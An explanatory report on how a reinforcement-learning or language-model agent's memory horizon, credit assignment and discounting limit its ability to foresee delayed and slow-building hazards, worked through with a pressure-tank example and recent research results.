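# How an agent's memory horizon limits which hazards it can learn to anticipate

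## Why what an agent can remember decides which dangers it can foresee

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action. Examples include the controller of a chemical plant and a chatbot that runs commands on someone's computer. An agent's *memory horizon* is how far back an observation can be and still affect what the agent does now. It matters for safety because many harms occur long after the events that warn of them. Once such an event is beyond the horizon, the agent responds to a dangerous situation exactly as it would to a harmless one that looks the same.

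Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. Agents built on language models face a somewhat different form of the same difficulty.

### The basic terms

The *reward* is the number the agent receives as feedback after each action, and it is negative if the action did harm. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from a starting point to success, failure or time-out. The *history* is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode.

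An agent that maximised only its next reward would not learn to avoid harms more than one step away, so designers have it maximise a sum of future rewards. This sum usually weights a reward d steps ahead by γ^d, where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number below 1. A harm 100 steps away counts for 37% of its size at γ = 0.99, but only about 0.003% at γ = 0.9. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that the discounted sum equals the expected total reward of a run that has probability 1 − γ of ending at each step. An agent with γ = 0.9 therefore plans as though its run would last ten steps on average.

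The *state* of the world is everything about the present that affects what happens next. An agent that can see the state doesn't need to remember its past, because the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. This case is called a *Markov decision process*. Often, though, part of the state is hidden, which makes the problem a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in an office building with unreliable sensors and corridors that look alike. If the robot chooses each action from its latest observation alone, it will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it has to use its earlier moves and observations to work out where it is.

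It could keep a full transcript for this purpose, but a more compact record exists. A *belief state* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, given everything the agent has observed and done. The agent revises the list at every step. If b(s) was its probability for state s, then after action a and observation o its new probability for state s′ is proportional to

O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s)

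where T(s, a, s′) is the chance that the action takes the world from s to s′, and O(s′, a, o) is the chance of observing o on arrival there.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row and a goal in the third. The other three cells look identical, and the agent starts by assigning each of them a probability of one third. A move goes the wrong way one time in ten. The agent moves east and does not see the goal, so its probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It moves east again, still sees no goal, and they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to think it is in cell 4, even though that cell looks the same as cell 1.

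If an agent computes its belief state correctly, no further detail about the past would improve its knowledge of the present state or raise its expected reward. A good memory can therefore be small, as long as it holds the right summary. But the exact calculation requires a correct model of the world and a list of all its states, and an agent that learns from experience usually starts with neither.

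### The tank example

Suppose an agent runs a pressure tank. At step 10 it uses a bypass valve for a routine job and leaves the valve slightly open. The pressure then rises slowly, by far less per step than the gauge's random error, so neighbouring readings show no trend. The agent can still save the tank by closing the valve until step 600, the *point of no return*. After that nothing can prevent a burst, and the tank bursts at step 650.

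The burst is a *delayed hazard*, because the harm comes 640 steps after the act that caused it. It is also a *slow-building hazard*, because the danger grows in steps too small to notice individually. The two often occur together, but they require an agent to remember different things. If the open valve had no effect on the pressure until a pump started late in the run, earlier readings would not help, and the agent would have to remember one fact, that the valve was open. If instead nobody had touched a valve and mineral scale was slowly narrowing an outlet pipe, there would be no event to remember, and the agent would have to combine many readings to tell the drift from the noise.

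In the tank as first described, either route works. The agent can remember for up to 590 steps that the valve is ajar, or it can detect the drift from a run of readings, which must be longer when the drift is small relative to the noise. An exact belief state would do both, since it would keep a high probability on "valve ajar" from step 10 onward and update its pressure estimate with each reading.

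### Four conditions for learned anticipation

An engineer who already knows about the valve can simply program a rule. An agent that has to learn about the danger needs four things to hold:

- The cue is still in memory at the moment of decision. This depends on the agent's memory horizon. If the agent keeps only its last 100 steps and misses the drift in the readings, then from step 110 it has nothing to distinguish its tank from a safe one.
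- Training linked the harm to its cause. This depends on the *credit horizon*, the longest delay over which training can connect an outcome with the action behind it. With a credit horizon of 100 steps, training discourages whatever the agent did between steps 550 and 650, and leaving the valve ajar goes uncorrected.
- The agent did not lose the lesson afterwards. This depends on retention in training. Bursts are rare, and thousands of uneventful episodes can overwrite what one burst taught.
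- The agent acts before the point of no return. Given the other three, this depends on its *safety look-ahead*, which is how far in the future a harm can lie and still change the present choice.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, separate the same capacities in a list of ten properties that they want from an agent that never stops learning. They observe that an agent can keep a skill after forgetting the event that calls for it, or remember the event after the skill has decayed. It can also give full weight to distant consequences when it chooses, yet fail to trace an actual consequence back to the action that produced it. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten properties. Their case for dividing the problem this way is an argument, and it takes an experiment to show that an agent can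 in fact have one of these capacities without another.

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, tested memory and credit assignment using two versions of a task in which agents walked down a corridor to a junction and had to turn toward one of two goals. In the passive version, a sign at the start showed the agent which goal was correct, and the agent lost reward immediately for any wasted step, so the only difficulty was remembering the sign. In the active version, the sign was one step behind the starting point, so the agent had to step back to read it, and that step brought a reward only at the end.

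The researchers compared two kinds of neural network: Transformers, which read a whole stretch of the past at once, and LSTMs, which compress it into a stored state of fixed size. In the passive corridor, the Transformer agents succeeded at lengths of up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM agents began to fail at 250. In the active corridor, both failed at 250. The passive corridor had already shown that the Transformer agents could remember the sign for far longer than that, but they could not learn that the step back had been worth taking. The networks were small and the training methods basic, so the figures do not set limits for current systems, but the experiment shows that an agent can have a long memory without a long credit horizon.

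In the tank, the demands on memory and credit assignment also depend on which action the agent learns. It could learn never to leave the valve ajar at step 10, which takes almost no memory but requires training to connect leaving it ajar with a burst 640 steps later. Or it could learn to close the valve at step 590, only 60 steps before the burst, but then it must remember the cue for 580 steps. This second plan only partly avoids the credit problem, because training must still discover that the valve is worth remembering. Ni and colleagues make the general point that what to remember depends on later rewards.

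Look-ahead can fail even when everything else works. Meinert and colleagues consider a plan that brings a benefit B now and makes a penalty C unavoidable d steps later. A discounting agent prefers this plan to a safe alternative worth nothing whenever B > γ^d C. The penalty gains weight as it approaches, but by then the agent may be unable to avoid it. With γ = 0.9, the tank agent weights the burst at about 0.5% of its true size at step 600 and at 35% at step 640, when it is too late to prevent it. With γ = 0.99, the weight at step 600 is 61%, so the agent has a strong reason to close the valve in time. But at step 10 even this agent weights the burst at only 0.16%, so a small saving of effort would be enough to make it leave the valve ajar.

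### When a long memory is unnecessary

Whether a memory counts as long-term depends on the agent. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (2024) separates short-term from long-term memory by how much history the agent processes at once. If 590 steps pass between an event and its recall, an agent that processes its last 1,000 steps needs only short-term memory, while one that processes 100 needs long-term memory. In some cases the gap does not matter.

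If the current observation reveals the state, the agent can act on that observation alone. A position sensor on the valve would reveal it, as would an accurate gauge, provided the pressure passes a recognisable level well before step 600. A designer may therefore find it easier to improve the sensors than the agent's memory.

Information about the past can also be stored in the environment. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) define an *artifact* as an observation that can occur only after a particular other observation. In their example, a reader folds the corner of a page to mark her place. When she sees the fold, she knows that the page was once flat in front of her. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, at least one observation can be dropped from it without losing any information about what comes next.

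In the experiments, agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. A simple learner with 16 adjustable weights per action and the shortest path marked on the floor earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. Without the path, the simple learners needed at least 256 weights to reach the goal. At one size of learner, the effect also appeared when the only path was a fading trail the agent itself had left.

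For the tank, the equivalent would be a tag that hangs on the valve while it is open. The comparison is imperfect because Martin and colleagues measured how large a learner had to be, not how many steps back it could recall. Their proof also assumes that the artifact is completely reliable, so it doesn't cover a tag that sometimes falls off.

The agent can also write notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* documentation describes a directory of files that Claude models can create, read, update and delete, and that persist between sessions. A note such as "bypass valve ajar since step 10" would remain in the file after step 10 had passed out of the agent's internal memory. But the agent has to write the note at step 10, when the valve looks unimportant, and read it before step 600.

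Reminders such as tags and notes supply only the cue. An agent that never learned what an open bypass valve leads to will see the tag or read the note and carry on.

### How a language-model agent differs

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that feeds it observations, carries out the actions it chooses and stores any information that needs to be kept. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, calls this software the *harness*.

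Such an agent can draw on two sources of information, as Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains. The model's *weights*, the numbers fixed by training, hold general knowledge, such as the fact that pressure vessels burst. Its *context*, the text it reads before each output, holds the particulars, such as the instructions, the gauge readings, and the command at step 10 that left the valve slightly open. The weights normally stay the same while the model is in use, but researchers are trying to change that. Meinert and colleagues describe Titans, a design with a small memory network that keeps learning during use, though the evidence for it comes from language modelling and text retrieval, not from agents that learn continually. Google Research's *The sleep framework* describes another attempt to let language models retain new knowledge.

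The division eases one of the four conditions. A language model can learn the link between open valves and burst tanks from accident reports and engineering manuals, so it doesn't have to experience a burst and trace the cause back over 640 steps. This helps only with hazards that people have written about, not undocumented quirks of a single plant.

The cue still has to be in the context when the agent decides. The *context window*, the most text a model can read at one time, now reaches a million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, in many of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows, so an early line can lose its influence while it is still inside the window. When the window fills up, the harness may replace older text with a summary (*compaction*), and the summary may leave out the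 valve. In one training run that *T1* (2026) describes, nearly all attempts at a full summary failed, and the agents repeated work they had already finished.

A large context window also doesn't carry information from one session to the next. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task, the amount of text a model can read and the persistence of information in the whole system, because a system can have a huge window and still start every session blank. Anthropic wrote, in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". If a session ends at step 300 with a valve open, the agent that takes over at step 301 will know a lot about valves in general but won't know that this one is open unless someone left a note or it checks.

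## Measuring how much memory and foresight a hazard demands

A designer can measure how much memory and foresight a hazard demands before building the agent. The *cue lag* is the number of steps between a warning sign and the decision it should change, and the agent's memory horizon must be at least that long. The *harm lag* is the number of steps between an action and the harm it causes, and the credit horizon must be at least that long. If an accident has one clear cause and one clear warning sign, the designer can read both lags from a timeline.

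Many hazards are more complicated. A decision may depend on several past observations at once, which requires more exact definitions. Noise may also hide the warning, which requires statistics.

### How far back the agent must remember

Ni and colleagues define four memory lengths. Each is the smallest number of recent observations that, together with the actions taken between them, can replace the whole history.

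- *Reward memory length*: the last n observations predict the next reward as well as the full history does. In symbols, E[r_t | h_{1:t}, a_t] = E[r_t | h_{t−n+1:t}, a_t] for every step t, history h and action a.
- *Transition memory length*: the last n observations predict the next observation as well as the full history does.
- *Policy memory length*: once the last n observations are known, older ones make no difference to what the agent does.
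- *Value memory length*: the last n observations predict the sum of future rewards, under a given policy, as well as the full history does.

The reward and transition lengths describe the task, and an engineer who understands the plant can often work them out. The policy length of a well-trained agent is what the designer actually wants to know, but it is hard to find before the agent exists. A theorem connects them. Among all the optimal policies for a task, take one that gets by with the shortest memory. For that policy,

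policy memory length ≤ value memory length ≤ max(reward memory length, transition memory length)

If nothing that happened more than 600 steps ago affects the plant's next reading or next reward, some optimal policy needs at most 600 steps of memory.

The proof of the left-hand inequality is by contradiction. If the policy used more history than its values depend on, another policy could use only the shorter history, pick the action with the highest value, and do at least as well with less memory. This contradicts the assumption that the original policy has the shortest memory of any optimal policy. For the right-hand inequality, Ni and colleagues write the value as a sum of future rewards. Each term depends on how rewards arise, how observations follow one another and how the policy acts, so the value length is at most the largest of the reward length, the transition length and the policy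 length minus one. Since the policy length is no greater than the value length, the policy length minus one is less than the value length and cannot be the largest of the three, which leaves only the reward and transition lengths in the bound.

The bound can be very loose. In a card task called Repeat First, the agent earns a reward whenever it names the first card it saw. The reward memory length reaches 831 steps in the longest version, but a policy memory length of 2 is enough because the agent can repeat its previous answer, which carries the information forward as a tag on the tank's valve would.

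### How far ahead the consequences lie

For credit assignment, Ni and colleagues look forward from a decision. Call an action *greedy* if it has the highest expected sum of future rewards under the agent's policy. The *credit assignment length* of a situation is the smallest n for which some greedy action a\* is already ahead of every inferior action a′ on the rewards of the next n steps alone:

c = min { n : Gₙ(a\*) > Gₙ(a′) for every a′ that is not greedy }

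Here Gₙ is the expected sum of the next n rewards. A policy's length is the largest value over all the situations it meets, and a task's length is the smallest value over its optimal policies. The current step counts as one, so an action that does harm 640 steps later has a length of 641 if nothing distinguishes it from the alternatives sooner.

Many learning algorithms update the estimated value of each situation from the estimate for the next one, so each update carries information about a reward back one step. The credit assignment length is also the number of these updates, made in reverse order along a run, that the agent needs before it can tell which action was better.

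How much memory and foresight a delay in a plant demands depends on what is delayed. Ni and colleagues worked out both lengths for three kinds of n-step delay. The examples in the table are added for illustration.

| What is late | Example | Memory an optimal policy needs | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward or harm | A spill that corrodes a pipe | At most 1 | At least n |
| The effect of an action | A valve that takes time to move | n | At least n |
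| The observation | A sample that goes to a laboratory | n | Can be short |

An agent that can see the state it is in therefore needs no memory during use to anticipate a late harm, but its training must be able to bridge the delay. When a measurement arrives late, the agent needs memory during use rather than training that can bridge the delay.

No one has a practical program that computes these lengths for any task. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the memory length grows exponentially with the episode's length. Ni and colleagues estimated the lengths for existing benchmarks by hand, which is usually feasible for a single known hazard too.

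### Working out the two T-Mazes

The passive and active corridors from the previous section, which Ni and colleagues call T-Mazes, illustrate the definitions. In this example, an episode lasts 250 steps.

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees the sign at step 1, walks 249 cells to the junction and turns at step 250. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal and loses 1/249 at each earlier step when it is behind schedule. A perfect run scores 1, and an agent that walks straight to the junction and guesses scores 0.5 on average. The memory length is 250, because the final turn depends on the observation at step 1 and nothing later repeats it. The credit assignment length is 1, because a wasted step is penalized immediately and the correct turn is rewarded immediately.

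In the Active T-Maze, the agent starts one cell to the right of the sign. It should step left, walk 248 cells to the right and turn at step 250. The schedule allows for the detour, so an agent that steps left first and one that steps right first collect the same rewards for 249 steps if they then keep walking. At step 250, the agent that read the sign earns 1, while the one that has to guess earns 0.5 on average. The credit assignment length is therefore 250, and the memory length is about the same.

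Only the credit assignment length differs much between the two mazes, so Ni and colleagues could compare the capacities by lengthening the corridors. They tested passive corridors of 50 to 1,500 steps and active ones of 20 to 500, with ten training runs at each length. Every agent received the whole episode as input, so no failure could be due to a short context. They also reduced the rate of random exploratory moves to one per episode on average, which left about 37% of episodes with none.

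These precautions support the conclusion that the Transformers failed in the active maze because of credit assignment. The agents' scores showed that they were reaching the junction, so exploration was not the problem. Transformers outperformed LSTMs at credit lengths of around 100, and adding layers helped at those lengths. At 250, four layers were no better than two.

The same pattern appeared in Key-to-Door, an image-based task. The agent has to pick up a key, collect apples for small rewards during a long middle phase, and then open a door. Picking up the key brings a reward only when the agent opens the door. Both kinds of network performed poorly when the credit length was 250.

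The Transformers' success at 1,500 steps in the passive maze did not carry over to Visual Match, an image task in which the agent sees a colour, collects apples and then has to choose the matching colour out of three. At memory lengths above 120, Transformer agents succeeded only about a third of the time, which is close to guessing. Ni and colleagues point out that the apples make up more of the total reward as the episode gets longer, so a smaller share depends on remembering the colour.

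Training also used a discount factor of 0.99. In a 250-step active corridor, this reduces the half-point gained by reading the sign to about 0.04 at the first step. Some of the failure may therefore come from the low weight on a distant reward, as well as from the difficulty of tracing that reward back to its cause.

### What later work has found

Other methods have exceeded the memory figure, including an earlier one. *Explain My Surprise* (2022) describes a method that trains the memory to predict uncertain outcomes before training the policy. It could solve T-Mazes of about 20,000 steps. *AMAGO* (2023) reports stable learning in the Passive T-Maze at 10,000 steps, where GPU memory became the limit. Exploration is also difficult at that length, because the agent has to make thousands of correct moves before the junction can test its memory.

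*ELMUR* (Cherepanov, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) extended memory much further. Its agent reads only ten steps at a time but carries a set of memory slots from each ten-step segment to the next. After training on short corridors, it chose correctly every time in corridors of up to a million steps. However, it learned by imitating demonstrations of the correct action, so it never had to discover from a late reward that the sign was worth remembering. The result therefore shows that the agent can store information over long spans, but it provides little evidence about credit assignment.

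Memory length also doesn't measure how much information an agent can retain. A million steps in the T-Maze is less impressive than it sounds, because the agent has to remember just one of two possibilities. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) recommends the task as a sanity check for algorithms that learn to use memory. When Cherepanov and colleagues had a simulated robot arm recall a colour, it succeeded in 89% of trials with three colours, but only 19% with five and 23% with nine. An agent that can remember one valve's position indefinitely may still fail to anticipate a hazard that requires remembering the positions of forty.

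The result on credit assignment has held up for the networks that Ni and colleagues tested, but not for every kind of memory. In *Stable Hadamard Memory*, Le, Do and colleagues (2024) ran Key-to-Door with middle phases of 250 and 500 steps. The six other memory designs they tried, including a Transformer, learned nothing useful, while their own design reached a high success rate at both lengths with the same learning algorithm. Their design multiplies each cell of the memory by a factor that depends on the current input, and chooses the factors so that their product over many steps tends to stay near 1. This makes the training signal less likely to fade as it passes back through those steps. They used only three training runs per design, but the result suggests that a better memory can lengthen the credit horizon as well as the memory horizon. In *Learning Memory Mechanisms for Decision Making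 through Demonstrations* (2024), other researchers gave a Transformer pairs of steps that mark which past event a decision relies on, which helped it with long-term credit assignment.

*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* treats memory and credit assignment as a single ability to connect events across time. It measures this ability by the *correlation horizon*, the delay between the end of an event and the decision that depends on it. Separating the two is more useful for safety work, because a longer context may fix a failure of memory but not one of credit assignment.

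The single-horizon approach does help designers notice that one task can contain many different delays, which is easy to miss. The researchers tested an agent with a context of 14 steps in a corridor task. It failed when every episode required a memory of 22 steps. When the requirement varied between 7 and 22, it had a high success rate and so appeared to have a good memory. If a valve might be left open for between 50 and 590 steps, the agent has to be able to handle 590, and a good average score won't show that it can.

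### How long it takes to see a slow drift

The definitions above leave out noise, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge. For a noisy gauge, the memory length under these definitions is usually the entire run, because every old reading adds a little information about the trend. That doesn't help with the practical question of how many readings are enough. The calculation below is original to this report but uses the textbook formula for the error of a fitted line.

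Suppose the pressure rises by d per step and each reading has an independent random error with standard deviation s. The agent fits a straight line to its last w readings. The slope of the line is d on average, and its standard error is approximately s√12 / w^1.5. The slope therefore stands out from the noise by

d × w^1.5 / (s × √12) standard errors.

The exponent is 1.5 because a longer window helps in two ways. It gives the pressure more time to rise, which contributes a factor of w, and it averages out more noise, which contributes a factor of √w.

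A reasonable threshold for an alarm is three standard errors above zero, which noise alone would exceed about once in 740 tests. If the drift per step is a hundredth of the noise (d = 0.01s), the slope reaches this threshold with about 103 readings. A drift ten times slower needs about 476 readings, or 4.6 times as many.

With a window of 20 readings, the figure is 0.26 standard errors, and it stays there however far the pressure rises. By step 600 the tank's pressure would be almost 6s above normal, but it would have risen only about 0.2s over the latest 20 readings. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off in about 0.3% of tests, compared with 0.13% without drift.

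The figure of 103 is a minimum. At that length the slope averages three standard errors, so the alarm goes off only about half the time. To catch the drift in 98% of cases, the agent needs about 144 readings. It needs more if neighbouring errors are correlated, as they often are in real sensors. An agent that repeats the test at every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm, so it may need a higher threshold and therefore a longer window.

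### Replacing a long window with a stored baseline

The agent with 20 readings fails because it no longer has a record of the normal pressure. If it also keeps one reading from before the drift, it can subtract that reading from the current one. The difference has a standard error of s√2, so at d = 0.01s the rise reaches three standard errors after 424 steps.

The same arithmetic gives the following results for the tank, if the drift starts at step 10.

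| What the agent keeps | Stored numbers | Step at which the drift reaches three standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 readings | 20 | Never |
| Last 103 readings | 103 | About 113 |
| One early reading and the current one | 2 | About 434 |
| One early reading and the last 20 | 21 | About 327 |
| Average of the first 20 readings, and the last 20 | 21 | About 117 |

Storing one extra number lets an agent that would never have noticed the drift notice it almost as early as an agent with five times the storage. The agent can even fit a line without keeping its readings, because it can compute the slope since the start of the run from a count, the sum of the readings, and the sum of each reading multiplied by its step number. The agent must gather evidence for longer when the drift is slower, but the amount it has to store can stay small.

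Trained agents can learn to do something similar. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, built an agent that stores up to 32 recent steps and a small summary of everything before them. Each time it reaches 32 steps, it rewrites the summary and clears the stored steps. It succeeded every time in a Passive T-Maze of 128 cells. A version that reset the summary at each rewrite succeeded 51% of the time, no better than guessing. In another task, the agent repeatedly had to find a key and a door in a dark room. It opened 29.1 doors per 500 steps, against 24.1 for an agent that used about the same amount of storage to keep only the last 40 steps. Shrinking the summary from four vectors to one made no consistent difference.

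Learning what to put in such a summary gets harder as the delay grows. *Memo* (2025) compares an agent that carries only a single, repeatedly rewritten summary with one that keeps all its past summaries, in a T-Maze with a corridor of 2,000 cells. The agent with the single summary learned much less stably and never scored perfectly on three checks in a row. The researchers had expected difficulty because the training signal for keeping the clue must travel back through every rewrite. A designer who already knows that the normal pressure matters would do better to store it explicitly than to rely on the agent learning to keep it.

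A baseline can also go out of date. If an operator raises the tank's working pressure at step 300, even an agent with a long memory horizon will give false alarms until it replaces the old value. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can replace outdated information, using a chain of T-Mazes in which each new sign cancels the last one and a grid of coloured cubes that sometimes jump to new places. Recurrent networks, which update a stored state at every step, did better than Transformers, which often failed when they had to replace old information.

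Slow hazards pose the opposite risk, because an agent that keeps adjusting its baseline to recent readings will come to treat the drift as normal. If the baseline trails the current pressure by 20 steps, the gap between them never exceeds 0.2s, and the agent can detect the drift no better than it could with the short window. It should replace the baseline only when it learns of a legitimate change, such as a new pressure setting.

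### The tank's figures

In these terms, the tank has a harm lag of 640 steps. Its point of no return is at step 600, so its cue lag is up to 590 steps. An agent that relies on the gauge instead of remembering the valve needs a window of about 103 readings if d = 0.01s. With a baseline, it needs far less storage.

The credit assignment length depends on what the agent does later. Under a policy that never closes the valve, leaving it ajar at step 10 has a length of 641, counting the step itself. Under a policy that always closes it by step 600, leaving it ajar at step 10 does no harm, and the longest remaining delay is the 50 steps between the last chance to close the valve and the burst. Ni and colleagues define a task's length by its optimal policies, so their definition can make the tank look easier than it is for an agent that has not yet learned to close the valve. It is safer to plan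 training around the 640-step delay.

The drift calculation also gives the slowest drift that the agent can detect in time with this gauge. At d = 0.01s, the fitted line gives a warning at about step 113, which leaves 487 steps to act. If the drift is ten times slower, the warning comes at about step 486 and leaves 114. If the drift is slower than about 0.0007s per step, the fitted slope will not reach three standard errors by step 600, even if the agent uses every reading since the valve opened. The agent would then need a more precise gauge or a memory of the valve opening.

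## Choosing how the agent stores its past

The tank agent can avoid the burst by remembering an open valve or by combining many gauge readings, and its type of memory determines which of these it can do. A *window* keeps only a fixed number of the most recent observations. A *running average* blends each new observation into a few stored numbers. A *recurrent memory* also has a fixed size, but training shapes how each observation changes it. *Attention*, the central mechanism of a Transformer, keeps every observation in the context and learns which ones to look up.

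### Windows

One camera image shows a robot's position without showing its speed, but a few images in a row show both. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (Efroni, Jin and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce *m-step decodable* problems, in which some function gives the exact hidden state from the last m observations and the m − 1 actions between them. The function must work for every sequence of events that can occur, but the agent need not know it in advance.

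When this condition holds, the agent loses nothing by forgetting what lies outside the window. It can treat each possible window as a single state, which Efroni and colleagues call a *megastate*, and learn with any method designed for a fully visible world. They prove that the best policy over megastates is also the best policy for the original problem.

The difficulty is the number of megastates, which can reach O^m × A^(m−1) with O possible observations and A possible actions. Four possible observations over ten steps give 4^10, or about a million histories. Adding a choice between two actions at each step raises the total to 537 million. An agent that learns about each megastate separately needs a number of samples proportional to O^m × A^m. For camera images, where O is enormous, Efroni and colleagues found an algorithm that needs a number of samples that does not depend on O. The number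 still grows with A^m, though, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid this factor on every problem of this kind.

In the tank example, a window that still contains step 10 at step 600 holds 591 observations. Even if the gauge could show only "high" or "low", the number of possible windows would have 178 digits. A neural network can use longer windows than a table can because it doesn't treat every window as a separate case, but it still has to learn from experience which of the 591 observations to ignore.

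### Windows with noisy sensors

A noisy gauge never reveals the pressure exactly, so the tank is not m-step decodable for any practical m. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, replace certainty with a weaker condition called *observability*. Take any two belief states b and b′, and let Ob and Ob′ be the probabilities they imply for the next sensor reading. The sensor is observable with constant g if

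‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ g × ‖b − b′‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. In words, beliefs that differ a lot must predict readings that differ noticeably. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has g = 1/2.

Golowich and colleagues then compare two observers who see the same readings and actions, one starting with the correct belief and the other from ignorance. After t steps, the expected difference between their beliefs is at most S × (1 − g⁴)^t, where S is the number of states. An agent can therefore discard everything older than a window and start again from ignorance, with little error on average. With ten states and g = 1/2, the bound falls below 0.01 after 108 steps. With g = 0.1, it takes about 69,000 steps, so a poor sensor can make the guarantee useless in practice.

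This result does not help with the open valve. Two tanks at the same pressure, one with the valve ajar and one with it shut, give the same predicted distribution of gauge readings, so g = 0 even though the beliefs corresponding to them differ as much as two beliefs can. Adding the valve sensor suggested earlier would fix this, even if the sensor were unreliable.

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) covers cases like the valve. Its definition of "decodable" differs from that of Efroni and colleagues, requiring only that a guess based on the current observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. If the gauge were exact but revealed nothing about the valve, the agent could read off the pressure and toss a coin for the valve. It would be right half the time in every state, so ρ = 1/2.

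Their method relies on at least one guess being correct, with probability 1 − δ, over about log(1/δ)/ρ steps. The agent doesn't know which guess is correct, so it keeps its recent history together with a probability for each step at which the latest correct guess might have occurred. Dobson and colleagues stress that the current belief may still depend on the entire history. In the tank, those extra probabilities would preserve information about the valve's position, because they would be higher for the steps at which the coin toss came up "ajar". A short window may therefore be enough if the agent adds a small summary of what came before it.

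Dobson and colleagues also show that a designer can efficiently compute the best possible ρ for a sensor, whereas computing the observability constant is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known or expected. But their planning algorithm, like that of Golowich and colleagues, is given a correct model of the plant rather than learning one, and its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

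### Limits on harm when the history is cut short

These results concern total reward, in which a large enough gain can offset a harm. *Constrained* reinforcement learning counts harm separately and keeps the expected total harm below a limit. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens to such a limit when the agent remembers only a window of its past.

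They assume that old information fades at a steady rate. Take two agents with different pasts and different beliefs, and give both the same new action and observation. The distance between their beliefs must shrink by at least a fraction κ, whatever the action and observation. Under this assumption, an agent that keeps its last l actions and the observations around them miscalculates the total discounted harm of a policy by at most

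2(1 − κ)^l / (1 − γ)²

where γ is the discount factor and the harm at each step lies between 0 and 1. To be safe, the designer subtracts this amount from the permitted harm and trains the agent to meet the stricter limit.

Suppose κ = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, so that total discounted harm can be at most 100. With a window of l = 20 steps, the possible error is 231, which is more than the greatest possible harm, so the guarantee rules nothing out. With l = 55, the possible error falls to 0.09, and a designer who wants to keep harm below 0.5 can subtract that error and train the agent to a limit of 0.41. For a disaster whose permitted expected harm is only 0.001, the window must cover at least 76 steps. With a shorter window, subtracting the error leaves a negative limit, which no policy can meet.

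Such windows are far too long for the algorithm that comes with the guarantee, because it keeps a separate entry for each possible window. Zaccaria and colleagues tested it on a 7-by-7 grid where the agent sees one of five labels, such as "near-hazard" or "edge", and chooses among four moves. With that many labels and moves, there would be more than 10^72 possible windows at l = 55. In their experiments, longer histories brought both reward and harm closer to their targets, but the main runs computed each policy's value exactly instead of estimating it from experience.

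The guarantee also applies to the average over the policies that the agent tries during training. Two policies with expected harms of 0.9 and 0.1 would together satisfy a limit of 0.5. Zaccaria and colleagues state that their result does not ensure that each policy, or even the last one, stays within the limit.

For delayed hazards, the assumption about fading is a bigger obstacle than the arithmetic. Suppose one agent is certain the valve is ajar and another is certain it is shut. If nobody touches the valve, the same gauge readings leave both certain, so the distance between their beliefs does not shrink. No κ above zero satisfies the assumption, so the guarantee does not apply to the tank. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2025) relies on the same assumption to show that the error in reward falls exponentially with window length. The paper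 explains that the assumption prevents the system from "being trapped in a subset of states". A tank that has passed its point of no return is trapped in this way.

The assumption would hold better if an operator closed stray valves and had a 2% chance of reaching this one at each step. The influence of the valve's past would then fade by about 2% a step. At κ = 0.02, the agent needs a window of 605 steps to bring the error below 0.1. Anyone relying on a finite-window guarantee therefore needs to know how long causes of harm persist in the plant, because delayed hazards usually come from causes that remain until someone removes them.

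### How "near-optimal" can hide a rare disaster

Most theorems about windows guarantee a policy whose expected total reward is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. This is a reasonable goal when mistakes are small and frequent, but it is a weak guarantee against disasters. The expectation weights each loss by its probability, so a policy that risks a large but rare loss can still be within ε.

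Suppose a burst adds a loss of 5, and an agent with a short window lets the tank burst in one episode in a thousand but otherwise acts perfectly. Its average loss is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. If the tolerance is 0.01, the agent counts as near-optimal, and it still would with twice as many bursts. The short window may be the reason for every burst, but it doesn't add to the loss in the other 999 episodes, because the valve is shut and the agent has nothing to remember.

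The belief bound of Golowich and colleagues is also an average over possible runs, so it has the same weakness. An expected difference of 0.001 between two beliefs could mean a negligible error in every run, or it could mean that the beliefs agree perfectly in 1,999 runs and contradict each other completely in one. If that one run is the one with the open valve, the only error that matters barely changes the average.

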